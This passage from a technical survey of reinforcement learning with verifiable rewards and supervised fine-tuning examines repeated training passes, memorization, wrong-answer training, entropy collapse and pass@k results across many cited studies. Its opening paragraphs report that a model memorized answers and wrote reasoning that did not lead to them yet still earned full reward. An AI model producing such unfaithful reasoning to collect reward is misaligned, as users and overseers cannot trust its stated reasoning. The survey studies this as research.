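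A second measure explained the mathematics results better. A judge model read each completion and decided whether the reasoning was consistent with the final answer and sufficient to justify it. Far fewer of Llama's correct completions met this standard. The researchers conclude that Llama had memorized many of the answers and was writing reasoning that did not lead to them. Such a model behaves like the imagined policy in the primes example, which writes "77" after any reasoning and still earns a 1.

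Llama gained 10.8 points on MATH500 before it saturated, so memorization does not fully explain the results. The faithfulness of the reasoning does not separate the models in every domain. In science, nearly all the models reasoned consistently, and on graph puzzles Qwen and Llama scored about the same. Only a combined measure, the variety of the faithful completions, ranked the models correctly in all three domains. The speed of saturation is also an imperfect guide. Qwen saturated at step 150 on graph puzzles, which the paper treats as a weak result, and at step 161 in a science run that it treats as a success.

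### Training sets with wrong answers

Training on wrong reference answers is another way to test for memorization, because a model that learns them is learning nothing useful. Rahman and colleagues replaced a fraction of the answers in sets of up to 2,048 problems with the model's most frequent wrong answer. This corruption is severe because the model can easily learn to give such an answer, as it could with the answer 4 to the sail problem.

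When up to 30% of the training answers were wrong, test scores stayed close to those from clean data in most settings. Qwen kept its gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong answers. Performance got worse from 50% onwards for Llama in mathematics and science and for Qwen on graph puzzles. Llama's training grade in mathematics rose almost equally fast regardless of how many answers were wrong, so it fitted wrong answers about as easily as correct ones.

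Wang and colleagues had corrupted the answers to their 1,209 problems more mildly, by adding or subtracting small random numbers. With 60% of the answers wrong, the six-test average fell only from 35.9% to 34.6%. With 90% wrong, it fell to 31.2%, below the 35.0% from training on the sail problem alone, even though about 120 answers were still correct. The 31.2% is only 2.5 points above the average for the format reward, so much of the apparent robustness may come from format correction, which does not depend on correct reference answers.

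### Preparing Llama for reinforcement learning

Rahman and colleagues then tested whether different preparation would let Llama learn from the same weak data. They started from the base version of Llama-3.2-3B and tried further pre-training on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, and SFT on 43,500 mathematics problems with either long worked reasoning or only the final solution. They combined these in four ways and trained each resulting model by RL on eight problems, on a set with 70% wrong answers, and on a majority vote, where the model's most common answer serves as the reference.

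After SFT with worked reasoning, training grades rose more slowly, more of the reasoning supported the answers, and test scores improved in the settings with eight problems and with the majority vote. SFT on bare solutions to the same problems failed in both settings. Combining the mathematical pre-training with SFT on worked reasoning gave the best results in all three settings, including the one with wrong answers, where SFT with reasoning alone was not enough.

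This experiment makes it more plausible that how well RLVR tolerates repetition depends on the starting model, because preparing the same model differently before RLVR changed the outcome. It does not establish that the faithfulness of the reasoning was the cause, because the texts with worked reasoning differed from the bare solutions in other ways. They contained about a billion tokens, almost four times as many, and may have taught problem-solving methods as well as the habit of justifying an answer.

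### Whether training only brings out existing ability

The main objection to all these results is that the models already had the ability and training merely brought it out. If so, a single problem is enough because the model learns almost nothing from it, and the experiments provide little evidence about whether a model can acquire a new skill through repetition. Some of the ability might come from test problems that were in the pre-training data.

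*Spurious Rewards*, a 2025 paper by Shao and colleagues, provided much of the support for this objection. Rahman and colleagues summarize it as showing that training with random or incorrect rewards sometimes matched training with correct ones, but they note that such results often did not transfer between model families. The formula for random checker errors implies that a grade unrelated to correctness has no effect on the pass rate on average, so any improvement must come from another part of the training, as it did with the entropy bonus.

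The single-problem study itself provides strong evidence for the objection. Without any training, Wang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B a prompt containing the sail problem and a solution that the model had written. Its average score over six tests rose from 22.4% to 37.4%, which is 84% of the gain from reinforcement learning on that problem. They conclude that the base model already had the ability to reason.

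Some results from the later study support the same conclusion. Training on eight science problems raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's MATH500 score by 32.3 points before saturation, as much as training on eight mathematics problems did. Training on eight graph puzzles raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 21.0 points, though the puzzles seem unlikely to have taught the model that much competition mathematics.

Two results suggest that the gains come from more than better formatting. With the same model and the same problem, rewarding the reference answer beat rewarding the format by 5.8 points on average. Yin and colleagues also studied Qwen3-4B-Base, which had few formatting problems to begin with, and sorted its MATH500 errors before and after training on 5,000 mathematics problems. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of answers to 19.6%, while correctly reasoned answers in the wrong format fell from 1.8% to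 0.6%. Better reasoning therefore accounted for about seven of the eight points of improvement, though the total was far smaller than the 37-point gain in the single-problem study.

Qwen2.5-Math dates from 2024, so its training data cannot have included the AIME 2025 problems, which makes contamination easier to test. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 4.6% on them before training, 7.1% after training on the sail problem and 8.3% after training on 1,209 problems. It scored 3.8% after training on the sail problem with the format reward, and 3.3% with the entropy bonus alone. Only training on the reference answers helped, which is evidence that contamination is not the full explanation. But the test has only 30 problems, so a gain of 2.5 points is less than one extra problem solved. Training the 7-billion-parameter model on one problem raised its score from 6.7% to 10.8%, and training it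 on 1,209 problems raised it to 14.6%, so the larger set may matter more on problems the model cannot have seen before.

The objection mostly leaves standing the claim that models tolerate repeated passes. Training on the same problems thousands of times did not erase the Qwen models' gains, whatever the source of those gains. But the objection does weaken any inference that a developer could teach a model an unfamiliar subject from a few problems. Even Qwen's results depended on the number of problems in graph puzzles, the least familiar of the three domains.

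### Passes in published training runs

Actual training runs usually make few passes. The table puts some of the runs from earlier sections next to the experiments on repetition.

| Run | Distinct prompts | Visits per prompt | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Knowing When to Ask* | 170,000 | 0.75 | 500 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 200,000 or 80,000 | 1.6 or 4 | about 10,000 |
| *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* | 1,000 | 5 | about 156 |
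| Yin and colleagues | 5,000 | about 12 | 60 |
| Wang and colleagues, MATH | 7,500 | about 34 | 2,000 |
| Wang and colleagues, competition problems | 1,209 | about 212 | 2,000 |
| Rahman and colleagues, eight problems, to saturation | 8 | about 2,400 | 302 |
| Wang and colleagues, one problem | 1 | 256,000 | 2,000 |

R1-Zero has two figures because its number of questions is uncertain. The PPO runs by Yin and colleagues sampled one completion per visit. Their 15 epochs amount to only about 12 visits per prompt, apparently because each epoch fit only four full batches of 1,024.

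Researchers make hundreds of passes over the same prompts only when they are studying small training sets. Large developers can often produce new tasks instead, so they have little reason to repeat a prompt that many times. *IQuest-Q1* built more than a million executable tasks from code repositories for a training stage before RL, and ran an agent on each one.

The experiments also provide little evidence about reusing old completions. Wang and colleagues made eight updates per step with rollouts from the policy at the start of the step, so the last update used completions that were seven updates old. Yin and colleagues made four updates per batch. Both groups used each completion for only one update and sampled new ones when they returned to the prompt. A developer who trained for hundreds of passes on the same stored completions would lose the protection that the first premise describes.

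### A single problem as the whole aim

Overfitting is harmless when a researcher wants the solution to one open problem and has no other use for the trained model. A completion with a correct proof surrounded by gibberish is still a success if someone can check the proof.

The difficulty is reaching the first success. When rollouts are graded 0 or 1, the policy learns nothing from the grades until one succeeds, and by then the problem is solved. Sampling from the unchanged model would find the solution just as quickly. If the pass rate is one in a million, two million rollouts, as in the runs by Wang and colleagues, have an 87% chance of including at least one success, with or without training.

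Repeated passes over a problem become useful when the grade reflects progress. If the task is to find a faster program or a larger mathematical construction, each improvement earns a higher grade, and the policy can build on it in the next round. As in coding tasks, partial credit carries the risk that repetition can reinforce a dead-end approach, and here no other problems in the training set pull the policy away from it.

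## Experiments on repeated passes with supervised fine-tuning

Developers usually stop SFT after one or two epochs, but several experiments since 2025 have made many more passes over the same written solutions, and in some of them the model improved.

### Where the one-or-two-epoch habit came from

Much of the case for stopping early rests on validation loss, the SFT loss on written answers kept out of training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, reported that OpenAI's SFT models overfitted on this measure after one epoch. More epochs still improved both a reward model's scores and people's ratings of the answers, so OpenAI chose the final SFT model by its reward-model score. This benefit did not extend to training the reward model, which tended to overfit after a single epoch.

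Many later developers kept to one pass. *HelpSteer3* (2025) describes SFT of a 70-billion-parameter model for one epoch on each of two datasets, using validation results to choose the checkpoint. On one dataset, the best checkpoint came three quarters of the way through the pass. *EvoLM* (2025) tested 1 to 32 epochs on 100,000 examples with a one-billion-parameter model. It supports the common choice of about three epochs and warns that too many can limit the gains from later RL.

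The number of epochs varies more in recipes for reasoning models. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) lists two epochs for Olmo 3, which had over two million examples, and two to three for DeepSeek-R1. It lists five for s1 and fifteen for LIMO, which both use a thousand examples or fewer. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses 12 epochs for Qwen models and 20 for a weaker Llama model on about 25,000 mathematics examples. So developers had already trained for well over two epochs on small datasets, mostly without testing whether the number was right.

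### Many passes over a few reasoning traces

Kopiczko and colleagues tested the number of epochs directly by training three base models on reasoning traces, which are long worked solutions written by a stronger model. The traces covered mathematics, coding, instruction following and general conversation, and each had at most 10,000 tokens. The datasets ranged from 200 to 51,200 traces, and each larger dataset included all the traces in the smaller ones. Training runs lasted from 1 to 256 epochs.

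Every update used one trace, so 51,200 updates could mean one pass over 51,200 traces or 128 passes over 400. Each combination of traces and passes was a separate run from the base model with its own learning-rate schedule. The researchers chose the learning rate that worked best for a single pass over the largest set, so any advantage from that choice should go to that run. The table gives average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA, a four-option multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

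| Epochs | Traces | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 2 | 25,600 | 22.6% | 18.9% | 16.2% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6% | 25.4% | 21.8% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 64 | 800 | 38.9% | 34.4% | 18.7% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

Olmo3-7B scored more than twice as high after 32 passes over 1,600 traces as after one pass over 51,200. In the RLVR experiment with a fixed number of visits, by contrast, 25 passes did only about as well as fresh problems.

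The gains levelled off when the models had memorized the training texts. Kopiczko and colleagues measured memorization by token accuracy, the share of positions at which the model's most likely token matches the training text. For Olmo3-7B, token accuracy rose from 76% after one epoch to 98% after 16 and 100% after 32. They recommend stopping training when token accuracy reaches its maximum.

Training past that point made the Qwen models worse. Qwen3-4B did best after eight epochs, with a token accuracy of 96%, and by 128 epochs it had lost more than half of that score. The runs with more passes also used fewer traces, so the decline may come partly from having only 400 examples. In a related experiment on mathematics traces, Olmo3-7B averaged 26.1% after 16 passes over 400 traces and 35.5% after 16 passes over 1,600. More data therefore helped at the same number of passes, although the larger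 set also meant four times as many updates.

Repeated passes also helped when the traces ended in wrong answers. Kopiczko and colleagues compared 16 passes over 400 traces that ended in a correct answer with 16 passes over 400 that ended in a wrong one. The wrong traces gave higher scores on GPQA (29.3% against 23.4%) and AIME 2024 (40.0% against 37.3%), and a slightly lower score on AIME 2025 (33.3% against 34.2%). The researchers suggest that the wrong traces come from harder problems, which may be useful to train on even when the attempt fails. Memorizing correct answers cannot explain the improvement, because the model improved as much when it was trained on wrong ones.

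### How much of the gain is learning to stop

After one epoch on 51,200 traces, Olmo3-7B finished 24% of its answers within the 30,000-token limit. After 32 epochs on a smaller set, it finished about 89%. An unfinished answer counts as wrong, so the single-epoch model could not have scored above 24%. On GPQA, where guessing would score 25%, all three models scored between 11% and 22% after one epoch.

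For Olmo3-7B on GPQA, Kopiczko and colleagues also report accuracy among the finished answers alone.

| Epochs | Traces | Answers finished | Right, of all answers | Right, of finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 31% | 13% | 43% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 62% | 28% | 46% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 99% | 40% | 41% |

The finished answers were no more accurate after 16 epochs than after one, so the whole gain on this test came from finishing more answers. The 16-epoch model may still have reasoned better, since the single-epoch model may have finished mostly the easier questions, while the 16-epoch model finished nearly all the questions with the same accuracy. In the main results, the totals for the same three settings are lower, such as 34% instead of 40% after 16 epochs, but the trend is the same.

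The reason repetition should teach a model to stop is less obvious. Each trace ends with one stop marker, so every run of 51,200 updates trained on 51,200 stop markers, whether or not the traces were repeated. Models need far less training to learn to end short answers. In an exercise in Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a one-billion-parameter model starts to end its answers properly after a few hundred updates.

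The difficulty with long traces may be reaching a conclusion at all. According to *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026), a model with too little SFT on long reasoning tends to repeat earlier claims and keep going without making progress. The paper uses the share of answers cut off at the length limit as a sign that the model needs more SFT. Repeated passes over the data might reduce this wandering by making the model more certain of each next step, and Kopiczko and colleagues found that entropy fell as the number of epochs rose. They leave the cause open, though they suggest that repeated passes may bring out abilities the base model already has. One way to test whether the single-epoch model has trouble with stopping or with reasoning would be to interrupt it before the limit and make it give an answer.

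### Replications and exceptions

*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) had already reported that, at equal SFT compute, training for a few epochs on less data beat one epoch on more data. The single-epoch models still scored lower after RL. However, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the score after RL, so the number of epochs that gives the best SFT score may not give the best score after RL.

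*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with a 14-billion-parameter base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, and mathematics traces with verified answers. Two runs each made 640 updates of 32 examples. Eight passes over about 2,500 examples gave 61.7% on AIME 2024 and 59.9% on GPQA, while one pass over about 20,000 gave 48.0% and 46.8%. A third run made eight passes over all 20,000 examples, also in 640 updates but with 256 examples per update. It reached 66.0% on AIME but processed eight times as many examples as either of the other runs.

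On several tests outside mathematics, the model's scores first fell below the base model's during training and later rose above them, so a developer who stopped after one epoch could have concluded that SFT doesn't generalize. The model's answers were longest when its scores were lowest, and became shorter as the scores recovered. This fits the explanation that the model has to learn to reach a conclusion, but Ren and colleagues also found more checking of intermediate results in the later answers. Sixteen epochs with the usual declining learning rate did not lower accuracy broadly. Accuracy fell across the board, even in mathematics, only when they doubled the learning rate and kept it constant for all sixteen epochs.

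Training on new data can also work better than repeating the same examples. In *Zipping the Thought*, Matsutani, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) trained models on chains of additions, subtractions and multiplications, then tested them on longer chains. They compared 64 passes over 6,000 examples with one pass over the same 6,000 and one pass over 384,000 different examples. When each step of the solution combined two operations but still showed both, 64 passes worked better than one pass over the 6,000 examples, but one pass over the 384,000 worked best. When the solution left out some of the operations, the extra passes made the model worse. Every answer was a whole number from 0 to 22, and memorizing the result may be easier for a model when the solution doesn't show how each step follows from the last.

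### Validation loss and task accuracy

In the runs by Kopiczko and colleagues, validation loss rose with the number of epochs while accuracy on the reasoning tests improved. This can happen because validation loss measures how well the model predicts one particular text. Suppose training makes a model more likely to begin its answer to the primes question with "Their sum is", and the probability of "Adding" at that point falls from 0.05 to 0.005. In a held-out solution that uses "Adding", that word then contributes 5.3 to the loss instead of 3.0, even if the model still arrives at 77 every time.

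O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found the same divergence on four commercial tasks. They work at Baseten, which sells services for running models. They trained on 5,000 examples per task for one, two, four or eight epochs. Validation loss was lowest at about two epochs in every setting, and by eight epochs it had risen 40% to 120% on the harder tasks. An automatic judge of task performance rated the eight-epoch models as good or better. Its ratings may overstate the benefit of the extra epochs, because Baseten had refined the training examples until they passed the same evaluation.

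O'Neill and colleagues nevertheless recommend about two epochs, because in about half of their settings further passes made the models worse at following general instructions. They also recommend new examples over repeated ones. In all 12 comparisons with the same total number of examples processed, training on 10,000 different examples gave a lower validation loss than making more passes over 5,000, by 16% on average. This doesn't contradict Kopiczko and colleagues, who measured accuracy, because validation loss didn't track the judge's ratings in O'Neill and colleagues' study. The ratings for the larger datasets used only 50 examples each, too few to settle whether new examples are better than repeated ones.

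Validation loss can still be a good guide on other tasks. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) fine-tuned models on programming problems and scored them by pass@100. On one benchmark, pass@100 was 88.4% after one or two epochs and 87.2% after three. The epoch with the lowest validation loss was always among the best of those tested. These differences are small, but the choice of measure may matter, because a model that becomes more certain of one approach can improve its first attempt while its other 99 become less useful.

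### Repeated texts and later training

A model that scores well at the end of SFT may have been changed in ways that appear only when someone trains it again. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, tested this with Qwen3.5-9B-Base, which already solved about 95% of the 221 test problems. All the training texts were the model's own correct solutions to other mathematics problems, so they taught it nothing new. Each of three models received 140 updates of 32 examples:

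- One model made about eight passes over 579 solutions, one for each problem.
- Another made a single pass over 4,480 different solutions.
- The last visited the same 579 problems as often as the first, but with a different correct solution on almost every visit.

Sheikh then trained all three on unrelated data. The mildest stage was one epoch of everyday instructions at the original learning rate. The two harsher stages used 20 updates at three times that rate, one on the same kind of instructions and the other on puzzles where the training text gave only the answer.

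| Training texts | Before the later stage | One epoch of instructions | 20 harsh updates, instructions | 20 harsh updates, answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same solutions, about 8 passes | 95.4% | 86.0% | 59.3% | 22.5% |
| Different problems, 1 pass | 94.6% | 94.8% | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Same problems, new solutions | 94.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 94.2% |

The model that revisited the same problems with new solutions was unharmed, so the damage came from the repeated texts. This is direct evidence for the first premise of the argument for RLVR, that new completions make it safer to return to a prompt. However, Sheikh's experiment did not include RL. Its new solutions all came from the starting model and were all correct, whereas RLVR samples solutions from a policy that changes during training, and also learns from incorrect ones.

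Kopiczko and colleagues made 128 passes, compared with eight in this experiment, but they measured their scores directly after SFT, when this damage would not have appeared. Every run showed a loss, though its size varied widely, from 12.6 to 61.1 points in the harsh instruction stage. The damage also depends on the number of passes. After about three passes over the 579 solutions, the 9-billion-parameter model still withstood both harsh stages, though two other models did not always do so.

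The loss was easy to reverse. After the harsh instruction stage, five updates on new reasoning examples closed 98% of the gap, so that stage had suppressed the ability to reason without removing it. Mixing a small share of the original solutions into a gentler instruction stage prevented the damage. A developer who plans no further training, or who can mix in the original solutions, therefore has less reason to avoid training on repeated texts.

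### The same prompts under both methods

The experiments so far vary repetition within SFT. Two 2026 studies compared SFT and RL training on the same problems and found that the number of written solutions affects which method does better.

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, pre-trained a one-billion-parameter model and applied RL and SFT to versions saved along the way. On grade-school mathematics, RL gave a higher pass@1 than SFT with one written solution per problem. SFT with all of the roughly 23 solutions available per problem did better than RL on pass@8 and pass@32. On harder competition problems, RL was at a disadvantage even against SFT with one solution, until the researchers added more mathematics to the pre-training data. They trained every model until it stopped improving, so the comparison shows what each method can achieve but doesn't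 equalize compute.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) matched the amount of data more closely in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B by GRPO on competition problems, with eight rollouts per problem, and tested it on mathematics and on twelve other kinds of reasoning task. RL raised the average score on the other tasks from 33.8% to 43.8%. SFT with one correct solution per problem did about as well as RL in mathematics but worse on the other tasks.

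They then ran SFT on more solutions to the same problems. With as many correct solutions as RL had found, about 39,000, SFT came close to RL on the other tasks. When they added about 98,000 solutions with wrong answers, to match the total number of rollouts in RL, SFT equaled or outperformed RL. They report that a separate check on compute supported the same conclusion. As in the experiment by Kopiczko and colleagues, SFT benefited from solutions with wrong answers, though here they were added to correct ones.

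The design favours SFT because the SFT solutions came either from a stronger model or from the model that RL had already trained. The best mixture took 90% of its solutions from the RL-trained model, which lets SFT benefit from RL's search without doing that search itself. The study provides little evidence about repeated passes, because 138,000 rollouts at eight per visit amount to about 17,000 visits, or roughly one for each problem.

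Formatting failures also affect the scores on other tasks. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, the model scored 9.2% before training, 45.7% after RL and 1.1% after SFT on one solution per problem from the stronger model. Guessing would score about 10%, so the model trained with SFT probably often gave answers that the grading software could not read, or no answer at all. Some of the apparent improvement in generalization from RL may come from learning to finish with a readable answer, as in the runs by Kopiczko and colleagues.

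### What a fair comparison must hold equal

A fair test of repetition would use the same starting model and the same prompts for RLVR and SFT. Matching the number of passes is not enough, because each time a prompt comes up, RLVR trains on a group of new completions, while SFT usually trains on the same text as before. If SFT did worse, the reason could be repetition, the smaller amount of training or the lack of variety.

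The number of updates, the number of completions in each update, and total compute should therefore match as well. Total compute has to include generation. RLVR generates its rollouts during training, but the compute used to generate SFT data is easy to overlook when another model has written it. Each method needs its own learning rate, chosen for the number of passes in that run.

The source of the completions is harder to equalize, because sampling from the current policy is part of what defines RLVR. A series of four runs could change one thing at a time:

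| Run | Completion on each visit | Source | Use of failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on fixed answers | The same | Starting model | Discarded |
| SFT on new answers | New | Starting model | Discarded |
| Repeated rejection sampling | New | Current policy | Discarded |
| RLVR | New | Current policy | Negative weight |

The difference between the first two runs would measure the effect of repeating the text. The third run would add the effect of sampling from the current policy, and the fourth would add the effect of learning from failures. Sheikh's experiment covers the first two runs for about eight passes. None of these studies includes all four runs for the hundreds of passes in Lambert's claim.

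The result would also depend on what the researchers measured. Checking accuracy only on finished answers would let them distinguish better reasoning from learning to stop, and retesting the model after some unrelated training would reveal any damage of the kind Sheikh found. They would have to choose the saved version by the same rule in every run, since comparing the best version from one run with the last version from another could hide overfitting in the first.

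## Which solutions the trained policy favours

In the example with completions A, B and C, training favoured the likelier of two right completions although both earned the same grade. In that example, one policy-gradient update with learning rate η changes the probability of completion *i* to

$$\pi_i' = \frac{\pi_i \, e^{\eta\, \pi_i (r_i - p)}}{Z}$$

where *Z* is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The update multiplies whatever probability is already there. In the first update, A gets a factor of 1.15 before the rescaling, while a right completion with a probability of 0.001 would get only 1.0007. A completion with a probability of zero stays at zero however many updates follow.

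The policy concentrates on the right solutions that the starting model already wrote most often, an effect researchers call sharpening. This suits a user who asks each question once, but it is a drawback for one who samples many answers and keeps the best. It is also a drawback for a developer who wants to keep training the model, because later updates need varied rollouts.

### Entropy collapse

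At one position in a text, the policy's entropy is

$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a)\,\log \pi(a)$$

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens *a*. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, and a choice at 99% to 1% has 0.06. In an entropy collapse, the average over positions and prompts drops to a very low level during training, and the policy writes nearly the same completion each time. *What Broke & Why* logged a fall from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps in a search agent, and blames a loop in which reinforcing successes leaves fewer alternatives to sample from.

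*CE-GPPO* (2025) derives how much one small update changes the entropy at a given position:

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\, \text{Cov}_{a \sim \pi}\big(\log \pi(a),\; \pi(a)\,A(a)\big)$$

Here *A*(*a*) is the advantage of token *a*. When likelier tokens tend to have higher advantages, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. Entropy rises when an unlikely token has a high advantage. A model whose most likely token is usually right therefore loses entropy on most updates.

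*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that tokens with positive advantages cause most of the entropy collapse. It also finds that the clipping threshold, updates on stale rollouts, and the diversity of the training data influence entropy. A developer who makes many passes over a few prompts changes at least the diversity of the data.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, studied how entropy and test scores move together. Their empirical formula, which *No Free Lunch* (2025) restates, is

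$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

where *R* is the score and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the run. The score rises as entropy falls, and when entropy reaches zero the score stops at *b* − *a*. If the search agent had followed this curve, its fall from 0.188 to 0.070 would have used up about 65% of the improvement available to it. For a long run the formula implies that a developer can estimate the ceiling early, and that passes made after the entropy has gone add almost nothing. Learning may slow down as well, since *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) notes that in training without entropy control, the entropy sets a limit on the length of the gradient.

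The curve can't be used to rank different algorithms, though. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several algorithms on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and found that those that kept more entropy didn't consistently score higher. With GTPO, for example, entropy fell close to zero early in training, but the larger model still ended with 71.0% on MATH500, compared with 77.2% for *DAPO*'s method.

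### Starting models that catch up

Sharpening raises pass@1, but it can lower pass@*k* when *k* is large. For example, on a test with two problems, the starting model might solve one 30% of the time and the other 2% of the time. Training might then raise the first pass rate to 90% and lower the second to 0.1%.

| Attempts per problem | Starting model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 8 | 55% | 50% |
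| 128 | 96% | 56% |

The trained model looks almost three times as good as the untrained model with one attempt per problem, but it does worse with eight because it now almost never solves the second problem.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B with versions that other teams had trained by GRPO. On six mathematics tests, the trained versions scored higher at *k* = 1, but the starting models overtook them once *k* reached the tens or hundreds. On one of these tests, Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter starting model led by about nine points at *k* = 128. The model from *DAPO* was almost 30 points ahead of its starting model on AIME 2024 at *k* = 1, but it also lost its lead as *k* increased. The curves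 for programming and visual problems were similar.

Yue and colleagues also followed one training run on 2,000 competition problems, with 128 problems per step, so the run returned to each problem about every 16 steps. Pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 steadily fell. The repeated passes made the model more likely to solve a problem in a single attempt but reduced the share of problems it could solve within 256 attempts, even among the problems it was trained on.

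The paper tested whether the trained model's completions were new. The starting model gave them high probabilities, similar to those of its own more likely completions, although the test covered only two problems. By contrast, SFT on a stronger model's reasoning produced a pass@*k* curve above the starting model's at every *k*. The paper concludes that RLVR, as currently practised, stays within what the starting model can already do.

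Low entropy explains only part of the trained model's lower pass@*k*. When its sampling temperature was raised until its entropy matched the starting model's, its pass@*k* improved slightly but stayed below the starting model's. A higher temperature varies the wording but may not bring back an approach that training has made very unlikely.

### Right answers by luck

Guessing also raises the score when *k* is large. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random each time would solve 64% of the problems within 1,024 attempts. A starting model that varies its answers more has more chances to guess right.

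*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes CoT-Pass@*K*, which counts a success only if the reasoning is correct as well as the answer. The paper compares Qwen2.5-32B with the *DAPO* model trained from it on five mathematics tests, using an 8-billion-parameter language model to check each completion several times. It reports that Qwen2.5-32B often reached right answers through flawed reasoning, and that the two models compare differently under CoT-Pass@*K* than under pass@*k*. These results depend on the checking model, which can misread a proof.

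Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read completions by hand. Among grade-school problems that the starting model solved less than 5% of the time, 24 of 25 had at least one completion with valid reasoning. On AIME 2024 the figure was five of six, but that sample is too small to rule out lucky guesses, which are the greatest concern on this test. Luck is a less plausible explanation for the programming results, since a guess will hardly ever pass a full set of unit tests.

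### Longer training

The runs that Yue and colleagues tested may have been too short to produce new strategies. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argue in *ProRL* that prolonged training uncovers strategies that the starting model can't reach even with extensive sampling. If so, many passes over the same prompts would add new strategies as well as make existing ones more likely.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a run whose scores on Codeforces programming problems suddenly dropped when the researchers continued it with the same settings. In other cases, progress stalled while the KL divergence from the reference model jumped. The researchers then made the current policy the new reference model and cleared the optimizer's stored averages of past gradients. Training then became stable and the model improved again.

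A later test gives the claim of new strategies less support. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with their starting models, all of which already wrote long reasoning. He sampled eight answers per problem and divided each change in pass@1 into three parts:

- finishing, which means answering before the token limit;
- reliability, which means being right more often among finished answers;
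- reach, which means solving problems that the other model finished eight times and always got wrong, minus the same count in reverse.

Finishing accounted for the whole physics gain of ProRL v2, a successor to the original model, at its own training limit. On problems that both models finished, ProRL v2 and the three other models trained under tight limits did show some gain in reliability. For the 16 models whose starting versions already finished in time, reliability added 3.2 points on physics and finishing added 0.2. Reach added at most 2.1 points on any of four physics and mathematics sets. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, by resampling or reading the answers, and confirmed only 3.5% of them.

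Eight failed attempts are weak evidence that a problem is out of reach, because a model with a 5% pass rate fails all eight about two times in three. This test can therefore count solvable problems as out of reach, which makes the small figure for reach more convincing. But physics is mostly outside these models' RL training data, so the physics results are weak evidence about strategies the models might have learned for the tasks they were trained on.

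### Results from 2026 on both sides

Several newer studies counted solved problems at *k* = 256. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested two models on 120 AIME problems. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) followed OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, through 13 checkpoints on GSM8K. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model to turn descriptions of programs into formal specifications, first by SFT and then by RL, and tested it on 300 problems.

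| Study | Task | Pass@256 before RL | Pass@256 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, first model | AIME | 61.6% | 61.4% |
| *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, second model | AIME | 68.3% | 66.8% |
| Bangera and Gupta | GSM8K | 94.5% | 96.9% |
| *AuXSpec* | Specifications | 85.7% | 96.3% |

On AIME, RL raised pass@1 by about nine points for both models, but that lead was gone at 256 attempts. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) shows that a trained model can solve about as many problems as its starting model without solving the same ones. In its experiments, GRPO lost 6.3% of the problems that the starting model could solve and newly solved 5.4%.

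The specification results are the best evidence for new ability. Within 256 attempts, the model solved 33 problems after RL that it had not solved before, and failed only one that it had previously solved. It also solved more problems in eight attempts after RL than in 256 before. The gap narrowed from 13.0 to 10.6 points between 128 and 256 attempts, partly because the trained model had few problems left to solve. With thousands of attempts, the earlier version might catch up.

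Bangera and Gupta take their figures as proof that the model already had the knowledge. The starting figure of 94.5% supports this for most of the test, but the rise to 96.9% is evidence against narrowing, and sharpening alone doesn't obviously explain it.

*Ring-Zero* (2026), a report on RL with a trillion-parameter model, offers a way to reconcile these results. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 rose throughout. A study that compares only the first and last checkpoints can therefore find a gain, no change or a loss, depending on how much the model could gain early on and how long the later phase lasted. *Ring-Zero* describes the early phase as bringing out abilities dormant after pre-training, which is a weaker claim than *ProRL*'s.

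### Solutions with almost no initial probability

Mathematics gives a reason to expect a limit. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove one for a simplified language model. They make four main assumptions:

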